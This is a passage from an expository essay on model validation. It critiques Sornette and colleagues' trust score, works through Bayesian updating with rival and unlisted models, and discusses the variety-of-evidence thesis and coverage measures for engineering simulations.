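| The number of foreshocks does not clearly depend on the size of the main shock | 1 | Marginal | 1 | 7.9 |
| Most aftershocks start at particular places on or around the area that slipped | 10 | Good | 2.4 | 18.8 |
| Earthquakes cluster on faults | 100 | Poor | 0.0004 | 0.0075 |

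The first property has a novelty of only 10 because many models with different mechanisms also produce the right mix of small and large events. The clustering of foreshocks and aftershocks has a novelty of 100 because it was surprising in such a simple model. The model gets the rates of these shocks only roughly right, but Sornette and colleagues considered the rates much less important than the clustering.

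With V at 18.8, they judged the model validated as a useful description of the statistics of earthquake records. But it does not reproduce faults at all, and they regard faults as central to the physics of earthquakes. The last test therefore cut V to 0.0075, and they concluded that nobody can use the model to predict earthquakes realistically. (They multiplied rounded factors. Exact ones give 20.0 and 0.0084.)

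Some of the earlier grades look generous. The model matches the mix of small and large earthquakes very well only when each slipping cell passes about a fifth of its stress to each neighbour, so this success depends partly on choosing a suitable parameter. The model also predicts that larger main shocks have more foreshocks, which seismologists do not observe. Sornette and colleagues think that real earthquakes probably lack this property, but they graded the fit as marginal because the data may be flawed. If they had left out the first test and graded the foreshock prediction as a poor fit, V would have been 3.7 before the last test instead of 18.8.

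### Quantum mechanics

Nearly all physicists trust quantum mechanics, so it is the ideal case. Sornette and colleagues list seven successes, most of them predictions that conflict with everyday intuition. For example, quantum mechanics predicts that measurements on two distant particles can be more strongly correlated than they could be if each particle carried hidden properties of its own. It also predicts that a magnetic field can affect an electron that stays outside the field, and that a gas of very cold atoms can collapse into a single quantum state. Experimenters have confirmed all three.

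Six of the seven tests have a novelty of 100 and a perfect fit, so each multiplies V by 2.9. One of these six favoured standard quantum mechanics over a proposed "nonlinear" version, which predicted that a pattern made by neutrons passing through two slits would disappear at a great enough distance. The seventh test, a precise measurement on beryllium ions, also limited how large any nonlinear effect could be. It has a novelty of 10 and multiplies V by 2.4. Together the seven tests bring V to about 1,400, which Sornette and colleagues call a lower limit because they left out many other successes.

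The figure is weak evidence of how well established quantum mechanics is. The formula limits each multiplier to about 3, so no model can score much more than 2,000 on seven tests. Physicists already knew that quantum mechanics had passed these seven. Any theory with seven important successes and no failures on the list would score about as high.

Physicists still test quantum mechanics even though they trust it. Sornette and colleagues attribute this to a "quixotic quest for absolute truth", a taste for surprises and the hope that an anomaly might lead to new understanding.

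### Market prices

The multifractal random walk is a model of price changes in financial markets. The changes are random, but their typical size, called volatility, varies over time in a way that looks similar on short and long time scales. Its designers built the model to reproduce certain known features of market data, including the long memory of volatility, so Sornette and colleagues gave it no credit for reproducing them. They were less strict with the earthquake model, which they credited for a fit that depended on a well-chosen parameter.

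The first test concerned how price changes are distributed over different periods. Over a few minutes, extreme changes are much more common than a bell curve predicts, but over a month the distribution comes closer to a bell curve. The model reproduces this shift well. Its design links different time scales, so the success was not very surprising and has a novelty of 10. The model also predicts that volatility responds differently to a shock from outside the market than to one that builds up within it. This prediction matched the data without further adjustment of parameters. This test has a novelty of 100 and brought V to 7.

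The model then failed two tests. It does not produce the sharp peaks and flat troughs seen in prices, or the accelerating bubbles that come before some crashes. Researchers disagree about how important these patterns are, so this failure has a novelty of 1 and cut V only to 3.3. The model also does not reproduce the leverage effect, the tendency of volatility to rise after prices fall. That failure has a novelty of 10 and cut V to 0.012. Giving credit for two of the features the designers had built in would have raised the final V only to 0.07.

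### Sunlight in cloudy air

Climate models have to estimate how much sunlight gets through clouds, but most at the time left out any variation in cloud cover smaller than their grid cells, which were a hundred kilometres or more across. Anthony Davis, who co-wrote the validation papers, had helped develop a model in which light takes many short steps inside clouds and occasional long jumps between them.

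The model correctly predicts that more light reaches the ground through broken cloud than through an unbroken layer containing the same amount of water. Every model that accounts for small-scale variation predicts this, so the test left V at 1. In the late 1990s, researchers learned to estimate how far sunlight had travelled through the atmosphere by measuring how much light oxygen had absorbed. Only the new model explained how the average distance varied with cloud thickness, so V rose to 2.9. A test using satellite observations of lightning was neutral, because nobody had measured the thickness of the storm clouds independently.

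The fourth test used measurements of how much the distance varies from one ray of light to another. Sornette and colleagues graded the fit as good and raised V from 2.9 to 7.0, although the model had not yet made a prediction for this variation. They argued that the data suggested the model would fit, and that other models had not yet predicted the average distance. A model hasn't passed a test just because the data look promising, though that may be a good reason to keep working on it.

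Newer measurements then showed that the model's simple formula holds only for clouds much thicker than is typical. The model failed to reproduce even the average distance, and V fell to 0.003. Sornette and colleagues add that the earlier fits had been misleading if taken literally. The model therefore deserved less credit for the second test than it received, but their method has no step for correcting an earlier multiplier. The correction would hardly matter here because V was already so low, but it would matter more for a model that later did well enough to recover.

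### Gases struck by a shock wave

Cuervo is a computer program from Los Alamos National Laboratory that simulates gas flow. Its testers compared its results with experiments in which a weak shock wave hits one or more columns of a dense gas (sulphur hexafluoride) surrounded by air. The shock rolls each column up into a pair of swirls, which later break down and mix with the air.

Cuervo reproduced both stages. It also predicted a bridge of gas between two structures that had looked separate in older experiments, and experimenters later found it with better imaging. Finally, it matched the growth of the flow's total power over time. Each of these three tests has a novelty of 10. In the finest details of the mixture, however, the program underestimated the variation in gas concentration by a factor of two to five. Sornette and colleagues gave this test a novelty of 1 because the measurement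 added little to what the images already showed. The final V was 6.5.

They considered this a significant gain but not enough to validate the program, and noted in their longer paper that one set of experiments could not cover all its intended uses. The bridge is the most impressive result, since Cuervo predicted something nobody had seen. But it counts no more than the other two successes, and even a novelty of 100 would have raised its multiplier only from 2.4 to 2.9.

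### The choice of when to stop

Stopping one test earlier would have given a V of 18.8 for the earthquake model and 7.0 for the cloud model. For the market model, stopping two tests earlier would have given 7. In each case the earlier successes were a poor guide to the decisive test, because it examined something the others had not. For example, good results on the timing and number of aftershocks are weak evidence that a model puts earthquakes on faults.

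The order of the tests also affects how a model's score appears to develop. Seismologists had connected earthquakes with faults decades before anyone proposed the sand-pile model, and economists had described the leverage effect in the 1970s, so testers could have begun with either. If they had tested the earthquake model against faults first, its V would have fallen to 0.0004 at once and ended at the same 0.0075, without ever rising above 1. Only the cloud model failed because of measurements that had not been available earlier.

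A modeller who wants a favourable score can therefore postpone or skip an awkward test. Listing in advance the tests that an intended use requires, and withholding a verdict until all of them are done, would make this harder. The list could still omit an important test that nobody had thought of.

### How far the scores depend on the ratings

Sornette and colleagues checked how the earthquake model's final V depends on the novelty rating of the fault test. Lowering the rating from 100 to 10 would raise V from 0.0075 to 0.07, and they would still reject the model. Lowering it to 1 would raise V to about 9, but they call that rating "arguably unrealistic", given the importance of faults. They conclude that the scores in their examples are qualitatively robust.

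The same check on the other models makes this conclusion doubtful. The table shows the final V when the novelty of one poor fit is changed and everything else stays the same. Published scores are in bold.

| Poor fit | Novelty of 1 | Novelty of 10 | Novelty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake model: faults | 9 | 0.07 | **0.0075** |
| Market model: leverage effect | 1.5 | **0.012** | 0.0013 |
| Cloud model: average distance travelled by light | 3.3 | 0.026 | **0.003** |
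| Cuervo: fine details of the mixture | **6.5** | 0.05 | 0.006 |

Every model ends above its starting value if the failure has a novelty of 1, and far below it if the novelty is 10 or more. Cuervo did better than the other three only because its testers considered its failure unimportant. They may have been right, but someone using the program to study how thoroughly two gases mix might well care about the fine details.

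Sornette and colleagues already knew the results when they set these ratings. Across the five cases, they graded 18 fits as good or perfect and six as poor. Three of the six poor fits have the lowest novelty rating, which none of the other 18 have. They give a reason for each rating, usually a plausible one, but we would expect the same pattern if knowing that a model had failed a test made the test seem less important. They had also worked on several of these models, though they still rejected three.

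### How many models survive

The conjecture that the share of surviving models falls as 1/n^τ comes from a footnote in the longer paper by Sornette and colleagues. They compare validation to a branching process, such as a family line that may die out in any generation. They expect most models to fail after the first or second test, so that only a few rare ones go through a long series. For the simplest branching processes they give a τ of 3/2, and they expect this to be an upper limit for real models. (In the standard theory, the chance that a line on the edge of dying out lasts n generations actually falls as 1/n, so τ would be 1. The figure of 3/2 belongs to the total number of descendants.)

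If the conjecture is right, the risk of failure declines as a model passes more tests. With τ estimated at 0.85, about 22% of models that survived three tests would drop below their starting value on the fourth, but only about 8% of those that survived ten would do so on the eleventh. If the risk stayed the same for every test, the share of survivors would eventually fall much faster.

The five cases are too few to show which is true. All five models had a V above 1 after three tests. One fell below 1 on the fourth test. Three of the others took a fifth test, and one of them fell below 1. Two models took a sixth test and both stayed above 1, but one of them fell below 1 on the seventh. These numbers give no sign that the risk declines. Sornette and colleagues fitted their estimate to the range from three to seven tests, with one outlier.

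The sample is also unlikely to represent models in general. Most models supposedly fail on the first or second test, but none of these five did, and quantum mechanics was included because it had already succeeded. A better estimate would require following a large group of models from their first test, including those that nobody considered worth publishing.

### What the failed models are still good for

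Sornette and colleagues still see value in the models that failed. They think the earthquake model can illustrate certain statistical properties of earthquakes and suggest new hypotheses. They regard the market model as validated for some aspects of the memory of volatility, and other researchers can add the mechanisms it lacks. Revised versions have already replaced the simplest cloud model, but its failure showed that measurements of oxygen absorption are a demanding test for any model of sunlight in the atmosphere.

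This is sensible and agrees with Parker's view that a model can be adequate for one purpose but not another. But a single V does not record the purpose. Someone studying how aftershocks cluster in time can ignore the fault test, so 18.8 is the more relevant score for them. For someone asking which towns are in danger, the fault test probably matters more than all the others together. Testers could keep a separate V for each use and rate the novelty of a test by its importance for that use. The earthquake model would then have a high score for one use and a very low one for another, and nobody would need to decide whether it was valid overall.

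### Later work on the idea

Engineers have since developed other measures of how far to trust a simulation. In *Demonstrating the Improvement of Predictive Maturity of a Computational Model*, Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal (2010) combine goodness of fit with the novelty of each test. They object that measures based on fit are "only part of the puzzle", because these don't address the range of conditions in which people will use the model.

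This objection applies to V. A good fit on a test with a novelty of 1 multiplies V by 1.16, so 20 such fits would bring it to about 19, slightly above the earthquake model's peak. All 20 tests could come from a small part of the model's intended range. A strict tester would give such tests a novelty below 1, but readers could not tell from V alone whether anyone had done so.

Hemez and colleagues instead use an index between 0 and 1. It rises as experiments cover more of the intended range, and falls as the model's errors or number of adjustable parameters grow. They applied it to a model of how the metal beryllium deforms at different temperatures and speeds. To measure coverage, they draw a boundary around the tested combinations of temperature and speed and compare the area inside it with the area of the whole intended range. A related paper, *Defining predictive maturity for validated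 numerical simulations*, recalculated the index for the same model as each new set of data arrived, and found that coverage mattered as much as fit.

Coverage is easier to check than an expert's rating of novelty, but it might not have exposed the earthquake model's failure to reproduce faults. Testers could find that failure only by comparing where the model's earthquakes occur with where real ones do, and they could cover the full range of its inputs without making that comparison.

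An engineering paper in *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* draws directly on the novelty rating of Sornette and colleagues. It calls a model robust if the gap between its predictions and the measurements stays about the same as new experiments come in. If the gap is small and steady, users can correct for it and make forecasts. If it is large or keeps changing, the model has probably left out something important, and the paper advises against using it to make forecasts for untested conditions. This replaces part of the expert's judgement with a measurement. Testers still have to choose experiments that differ from the earlier ones, since repeating the same experiment would also keep the gap steady.

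## Bayesian updating over a series of tests

Unlike a trust score such as V, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a model is good enough. An engineer can compare this probability directly with the risk they are willing to take. To calculate it, testers must specify the alternatives to the model and how often each would have passed the same tests.

### From one test to the next

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core rules for degrees of belief, which Bayesians call credences. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, the credences in them should add up to 1. When new evidence arrives, a person should revise each credence by Bayes' rule, written here for probabilities instead of odds:

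new probability = old probability × chance of the result if the possibility is true / overall chance of the result

Statisticians call the probability before a test the prior and the probability after it the posterior. The overall chance of a test result is the average of its chances under each possibility, weighted by the priors. The posterior from each test becomes the prior for the next test.

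Suppose a tester gives a model a prior probability of 0.3. A known rival, which makes the same predictions for the planned tests, gets 0.2, and everything else gets 0.5. The model has a 0.95 chance of passing each test if either it or the rival is right, and a 0.2 chance if something else is right. The overall chance of passing the first test is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.575. A pass therefore raises the model's probability to 0.285/0.575, or about 0.50.

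| Results so far | Model | Rival | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One pass | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Two passes | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Three passes | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Ten passes | 0.60 | 0.40 | under 0.001 |

The calculation assumes that if we knew which possibility was right, the result of one test would not help us predict the result of the next. The order of the results then makes no difference, and the tester can process them one at a time or all together.

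A failure updates the probabilities in the same way. If the model fails a fourth test after three passes, its probability drops from 0.59 to 0.52, and the probability of everything else rises from 0.01 to 0.13. The drop is small because the earlier passes had almost ruled out everything else, and even a correct model fails one test in 20.

### The ceiling set by a rival

The first three passes nearly eliminate every other possibility, but they leave the odds between the model and its rival at 3 to 2. However many such tests the model passes, its probability can't exceed 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. The two aquifer models that predicted the same water levels were in this position.

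To get past the ceiling, the tester needs a test on which the model and its rival make different predictions. Suppose the model would have only a 0.1 chance of passing a fourth test if the rival were right, and the other chances stay the same. A pass would raise the model's probability from 0.59 to 0.93, while a failure would cut it to 0.08 and raise the rival's to 0.91.

Such a test also reduces disagreement between people who started with different priors. A more sceptical tester might give the model 0.1, the rival 0.2 and everything else 0.7. After three ordinary passes, this tester's probability for the model is 0.33, and more ordinary passes cannot raise it. Passing the fourth test raises it to 0.82, much closer to the first tester's 0.93. Testers who still cannot agree on a prior sometimes use the least favourable one.

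### Alternatives that nobody has listed

Sornette and colleagues rejected Bayes' theorem for validation. They concluded that it cannot assess a single model in isolation, because calculating the overall probability of the data requires at least one other model to average over.

The example avoided this problem by assuming that the model would have a 0.2 chance of passing if something else were right. If the true figure were 0.5, three passes would raise the model's probability to 0.52 instead of 0.59. If the figure were 0.9, the model's probability would rise only from 0.30 to 0.32. It is hard to see how anyone could work out this figure for alternatives nobody has described.

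A single figure is also unlikely to hold for a whole series of tests. Suppose a tenth of the probability for everything else belongs to unknown theories that make the same predictions as the model, and that the model has about a 12% chance of passing each test if one of the other theories is right. The average chance of a pass across all these theories is still 0.2 on the first test. But each pass shifts probability towards the theories that predicted it, so the average rises to 0.51 on the second test and 0.85 on the third. The unknown theories also lower the highest probability the model can reach from 0.6 to about 0.55, and nobody can design a test to separate the model from a rival they haven't thought of.

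Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model tuning in engineering*, distinguish whether evidence favours a hypothesis over a named rival from whether it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. The second question requires comparing the hypothesis with all its alternatives together. Bayes' theorem can therefore be applied to a single model, but it doesn't supply the numbers needed for that comparison. Comparing the model with a named rival avoids this difficulty. After the fourth test in the example, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of the model over its rival, whatever we assume about the other alternatives.

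The method that Sornette and colleagues prefer also has this problem. Their trust multiplier compares the model's fit with a reference value for "all the rest", which they suggest setting by convention. A Bayesian could also adopt a convention, but it seems better to treat the value as an estimate that people can dispute. For example, they could check it against how often earlier models that turned out to be wrong had passed similar tests.

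Beisbart (2019), in *Simulation Validation from a Bayesian Perspective*, defends updating as a workable way to validate simulations with data, and argues that it goes beyond calibration. Beisbart also explains that a simulation can deserve some trust before any test, because the equations behind it may already be credible. This support is only indirect, since a simulation solves the equations partially and approximately at best. For instance, someone might be 90% confident that the equations are good enough and 80% confident that the program solves them accurately enough. If these judgements are independent, the probability that both are true is about 72% before testing. This gives the tester a reason for choosing that prior, but it doesn't help them estimate how often the model would pass if it were wrong.

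### Dividing up the errors

Engineers can use two hypotheses about the size of a model's error to cover all the alternatives without listing them. One hypothesis is that the error lies within a stated margin, and the other is that it lies outside, so one of the two must be true. Ling and Mahadevan develop this approach in *Quantitative model validation techniques*, building on earlier work by Rebba and Mahadevan.

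To calculate the chance of the data under each hypothesis, the tester also has to say how probable each error is. Ling and Mahadevan treat all errors within the margin as equally probable if the model is acceptable, and all errors outside it as equally probable if the model is not. They need an upper limit on the size of the errors outside the margin, because nobody can spread a probability evenly over an infinite range.

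In the earlier example, a model predicted that a quantity would be 100, its users could not tolerate an error of 5, and single measurements scattered with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose four measurements average 101. The probability density of this result averages about 0.067 over errors smaller than 5 and about 0.011 over errors between 5 and 20, in either direction. The ratio of these two densities, the Bayes factor, is about 6.2. If the tester started with even odds, the probability that the model is acceptable is now 6.2/7.2, or 86%.

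The answer depends on the largest error that the tester considers possible:

| Largest possible error | Probability that the model is acceptable, 4 measurements | Probability that the model is acceptable, 32 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 86% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 95% | 99.9% |

With the same four measurements, raising the limit from 10 to 50 raises the probability from 71% to 95%. Four measurements easily rule out an error of 40, so a tester who assumes that unacceptable models are usually wrong by that much will easily conclude that this model is acceptable. Ling and Mahadevan warn that such limits affect the Bayes factor and that testers should choose them carefully from the available information. With 32 measurements, the choice matters much less.

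Physics sometimes provides the limit. Ling and Mahadevan tested a model that predicts how strongly the surrounding gas damps the movement of tiny electrical switches, whose damping coefficient must lie between 0 and 1. They had 35 measurements at each of four gas pressures and used a margin of 0.025. At the lowest pressure, the model's predictions were always too high. Five of the 35 comparisons went against the model when they tested its whole predicted distribution, and 10 did when they used separate interval tests for overestimates and underestimates.

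Ling and Mahadevan then multiplied the Bayes factors at each pressure to get an overall factor for that pressure. At the highest pressure, 16 of the 35 comparisons went against the model on at least one of the two interval tests, yet the overall factor still favoured the model on both. A long product can therefore hide many poor results, much as V can. They also looked at the individual comparisons and concluded that the model agreed better with the data at the two middle pressures.

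A Bayes factor doesn't necessarily extract more information from the data than a significance test. When Ling and Mahadevan tested the whole distribution and required a Bayes factor of at least 2.88 instead of 1, the model failed exactly as often as it had in a significance test at the 5% level. For a single measurement that follows a bell curve, both methods depend on the same gap between prediction and result.

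The main benefit of Bayesian updating is that it gives the user a probability, so they don't have to choose between relying on the model completely and discarding it. Someone who thinks the model has an 86% chance of being acceptable can give its prediction a weight of 86% and spread the other 14% over the range of the alternative.

### When every model is false

Because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. This is awkward because, as Parker pointed out, scientists know from the start that most models are false. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that most statisticians do not believe their models are true, so their prior belief in the whole set of models they are considering "is not 1 but 0".

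Adding "none of the above" to the list does not solve this. Gelman and Shalizi argue that even if we could calculate the probability of the data under that option, including it would generally change the other probabilities substantially.

Analysts can still do the calculation by pretending that one of the listed models is true. Updating then tends to favour whichever model comes closest to the distribution of the data. Suppose one model predicts 100, another predicts 108, and the true value is 105. If the two start with equal probabilities and 100 measurements average 105, the odds favour the second model by about 3,000 to 1. The tester is then more than 99.9% confident in a model that is wrong by 3, and more measurements would only increase that confidence.

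Probabilities of this kind make sense if one of the listed models is true and we don't know which. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* calls this the "M-closed" case, and considers it sensible there to average the models' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Gelman and Shalizi say they have never seen such a case in practice. Under the likelihood principle, all the evidence in an experiment lies in how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Fletcher (2013) makes the related point in *Model Verification and the Likelihood Principle* that this principle presupposes a statistical model that fits well enough, which scientists have to check separately.

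### Checking the model

Gelman and Shalizi recommend using Bayesian methods to estimate a model's parameters, but not to decide how probable the model is. After fitting the model, the analyst should test it with a posterior predictive check. This means using the fitted model to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, then looking for ways in which the real data differ from the simulated data.

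For example, an analyst might have 32 measurements from eight sessions and a model that assumes every measurement has an independent error. The analyst could compare how widely the session averages vary in the real data and in 1,000 data sets simulated from the model. If the averages vary as widely in only three of the simulations, the measurements within a session probably share an error. The analyst can run this check without a rival model, so it is the kind of test against "all the rest" that Sornette and colleagues thought Bayesians could not offer. Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer graphs to a single number because a graph can also show what is wrong.

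They illustrate this with research on income and voting in the United States. Gelman and other researchers began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that the model did not fit, so the researchers let the effect vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in how they voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model failed when they used it to study ethnic groups, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

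In another study, Gelman and a colleague examined what happens when US states redraw their electoral districts. They first assumed that redrawing shifted the advantage between the parties by a constant amount, but a graph showed that this was wrong. Redrawing mainly reduced existing bias, whichever party it favoured. Comparing the original model's probability with that of a similar model might never have revealed this, because both could have contained the same mistake.

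Gelman and Shalizi would rather combine two competing models than choose between them. Political scientists had compared a theory that people vote for the party closest to their own views with a theory that they prefer parties on their side of an issue, especially those with stronger positions. Gelman and Shalizi suggest a larger model in which voters do both. They also distrust the probabilities that come from comparing such models, because assumptions that barely affect the estimates within each model can greatly change the comparison. The upper limit on errors in the table above has a similar effect.

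They think trust in a model can still grow. When severe tests fail to find a particular error, they write, conclusions about that aspect of the world "become more credible". This is close to Mayo's view. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) describes Gelman's approach as "falsificationist" Bayesianism and notes its debt to Popper.

Some statisticians think posterior predictive checks have too little power, partly because the analyst has already fitted the model to the data used in the check. The approach also doesn't estimate the probability of a serious error, so an engineer who learns that a dam model passed several good checks still doesn't know whether that probability is 1% or 20%.

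### The probability that a model is adequate

Testers can fill this gap by assigning a probability to the claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, which is the claim Parker proposed testing. Steele and Werndl note that such a claim can serve as a Bayesian hypothesis. Even if the claim that a quantity is exactly 100 may deserve a probability of zero, the claim that it lies within 5 of 100 may deserve a higher one. Ling and Mahadevan's interval hypotheses are claims of this second kind.

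Two models can both be adequate even if they cannot both be true, so a rival does not always limit the probability that a model is adequate. If someone wants to use the model only where it and its rival make the same predictions, it will be adequate if either of them is right. After three passes, the probability of that is at least 0.59 + 0.40, or 0.99. The ceiling of 0.6 matters only to someone who wants to use the model where the two disagree. Similarly, a water manager who only needs to know the current water levels can use either aquifer model, but one planning a new well needs to know which is right.

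Some critics of Bayesian methods reject even this version. According to Steele and Werndl, these critics think scientists should focus on how accurately a method of fitting models predicts in the long run, rather than on whether any hypothesis about a model is true. Someone deciding whether to use a particular model still needs to judge that model, though the method's long-run record could help them choose a prior.

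Gelman and Shalizi's objection has less force against claims that a model is adequate, since they say a model needs to resemble the source of the data only "closely enough, in the respects which matter to us". But a probability of adequacy still depends on assumptions about how the measurements scatter and which errors are possible, so testers have good reason to check those assumptions in the way Gelman and Shalizi recommend before relying on the result.

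With a probability of adequacy, users can make the decision that V left open. The engineer who stood to lose 20 times as much from a bad model as they would gain from a good one needed a probability above about 95%. After three ordinary passes, this engineer could use the model wherever it agrees with its rival. Where the two disagree, the probability is only 93% even after a pass on the fourth test, so the engineer should test further. Someone who needed only 67% could already use the model under both sets of conditions.

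## Why different tests count for more than repeated ones

Testers can multiply the odds factors of several passes only if the tests are independent. Repeating a test often breaks this condition, because whatever misled the tester the first time may do so again. This is the main argument for the variety-of-evidence thesis. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* defines the thesis as the claim that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal.

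EASE's *B – Triangulation* (2018) summarises similar advice from a *Nature* article by Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith. They report estimates that only about 40% of published findings replicate reliably, but they think replication is not enough. They recommend triangulation, or approaching one question with several methods whose assumptions and weaknesses are unrelated. If the methods agree, a flaw in one is less likely to explain the result.

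### Passing twice for one wrong reason

Suppose a tester times falling balls with an electronic timer. The timer has a 10% chance of having a bug that lets every model pass, perhaps by recording the model's prediction instead of the measurement. If the timer works, each test has a significance level of 5% and a power of 90%.

With one timer, a wrong model passes both tests if the timer has the bug (10%) or if the timer works but both tests miss the error (0.9%), a total of 10.9%. With a different timer for each test, the wrong model has a 19% chance of passing each one, and so a 3.6% chance of passing both. A correct model passes both tests about 91% of the time either way. Two passes therefore multiply the odds that the model is correct by 8.4 with one timer and by 25 with two.

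| Passes in a row | Odds factor, one timer | Odds factor, a different timer each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 25 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 127 |
| 10 | 6.4 | about 10 million |
| 50 | 1.7 | over 10³⁵ |

With one timer, the evidence for the model becomes weaker after the third pass. Even a correct model should fail about one test in 20, so 50 straight passes suggest that something is wrong with the timer. If the tester started with even odds on the model, the probability of a bug in the timer is about 74% after those 50 passes. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the prime-number tests had underestimated the error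 rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

The very large numbers in the right-hand column depend on the timers sharing no faults. If they all send their readings to one computer, and there is a 1% chance that the computer has a bug of the same kind, the odds factor cannot exceed 100. Checking the computer could raise that limit, which no number of extra timers would do.

In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, Hudson (2026) denies that agreement between different methods has any special force. The usual argument assumes that the methods are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Hudson argues that an experiment and a trivially modified repeat of it seem to meet this condition too, so independence can't explain why anyone should want diverse methods. But two runs with the same timer don't meet the condition, since a bug in the timer may affect both.

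Hudson considers a similar answer, that repeats share causes unrelated to the truth of the claim, and replies that many shared causes are irrelevant, as when two reports are both written in blue ink. Hudson adds that agreement among people who know nothing about a subject is worthless, however different their backgrounds. Both points are correct, but they limit the thesis rather than refute it. The tester has to know which shared features could produce a false pass, and each test needs some ability to detect errors on its own.

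### When repetition is better

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to the thesis and developed them further in a 2003 book. Their model in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* assumes that an instrument either always gives the right result or gives results at random. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a pass 10% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two passes from the same instrument then multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by 26, but one pass from each of two such instruments multiplies them by only about 12.

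The single instrument does better because an unreliable one would give two passes in a row only 1% of the time. The second pass is good evidence that the instrument is reliable, which makes the first pass more credible too. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a pass, repetition is better whenever (1 − r)(1 − a) is greater than 1/2. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

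This case depends on unreliable instruments behaving randomly. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) instead assumes that a faulty instrument always errs in the same direction, as the timer with the bug does. A second pass on the same question with the same instrument then adds nothing, so the odds factor in the example stays at 3.5, while with two instruments it still reaches about 12. Claveau found exceptions when instruments were partly independent, but only if they were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2021) argues that these exceptions result from Claveau's measure of independence and that a better measure avoids them.

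Bovens and Hartmann also showed that passing a test of a different prediction can lower confidence in a hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier give an example in which this happens even though the instrument is probably reliable and any bias is systematic. A prediction comes true 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The instrument is 75% likely to be reliable and has about an 8% chance of always reporting success. One reported success raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second success from the same instrument, on a different prediction with the same probabilities, lowers it to 67%. Both predictions would come true only about 11% of the time even if the hypothesis were true, so two reported successes make the tester suspect that the instrument always reports success.

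Validation tests rarely look like this, because an acceptable model is supposed to pass most of them. Claveau and Grenier find that repeating a test can beat testing a different prediction only if the probabilities that a true hypothesis and a false one pass the test add up to less than 1. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, a true hypothesis passes with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.20, which add up to 1.15. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb", which seems fair as a verdict on the general claim. Testers who know the error rates of their tests can often tell whether their case is an exception.

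Real instruments are seldom perfect or completely uninformative. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* allows reliable instruments to make random errors and biased ones to respond partly to the truth. The thesis then fails in considerably fewer cases and holds in most realistic ones. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, illustrate the result with medical studies. Suppose a sound study supports a true hypothesis 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, while a biased study always supports a true one. Two positive results from the same source are then better than two from different sources only if the biased study would support a false hypothesis less than 6.25% of the time, in which case it is hardly biased at all. (Their worked example gives 21%, but it mixes up the error rates.)

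Testers can also address doubts about an instrument by testing the instrument itself. Bovens and Hartmann describe archaeologists who check a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. If the technique gets those dates right, the archaeologists can trust its other results more. This may be more useful than repeating the original measurement.

### Measuring how far the tests reach

The variety of a set of tests is harder to measure. Landes (2018), in *Variety of Evidence*, proposes a measure based on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty, and finds that more varied evidence gives stronger support in many models but not all. *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* (2022) objects that two recent probability-based measures depend on how the evidence is worded, not on the evidence itself.

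Engineers often use a simpler measure:

coverage = volume spanned by the tests / volume of the intended range of use

Suppose engineers want to use a model over a temperature range of 400 degrees and a pressure range of 2 atmospheres. In units of 100 degrees and one atmosphere, this is a rectangle of 4 by 2, with an area of 8. Coverage is the share of that area inside the tests' convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around them. The engineers run four tests at the corners of a smaller rectangle, 2 by 1, in one corner of the large one, so coverage is 2/8, or 25%. A hundred more tests inside the small rectangle would not increase coverage, but one test at the opposite corner of the large rectangle would raise it to 50%.

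Egeberg (2014), in *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for Calibration and Validation*, lists four requirements for a measure of coverage. It should rise with each test under new conditions, be higher for evenly spread tests than for clustered ones, distinguish predictions between tested conditions from predictions beyond them, and be objective. Egeberg found that no existing measure met all four, and proposed one based on the distance to the nearest test. The rubber-band measure fails the first requirement because a test at a new point inside the band doesn't raise coverage. Four tests at the corners of the large rectangle would give 100% coverage with nothing tested in the middle.

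Coverage is also harder when a model has more inputs. Tests that span 80% of each input's range cover at most 64% of the whole range if there are two inputs, and at most 11% if there are ten. With ten inputs, the engineers would need at least 11 tests to get any coverage, because fewer points cannot enclose a ten-dimensional volume.

### The beryllium study

Hemez and colleagues call their index of coverage, error and adjustable parameters the Predictive Maturity Index (PMI). Its formula is:

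PMI = η × (N_R/N_K)^0.5 × (1 − δ)^0.25 × exp[(1 − η²)² − δ²]

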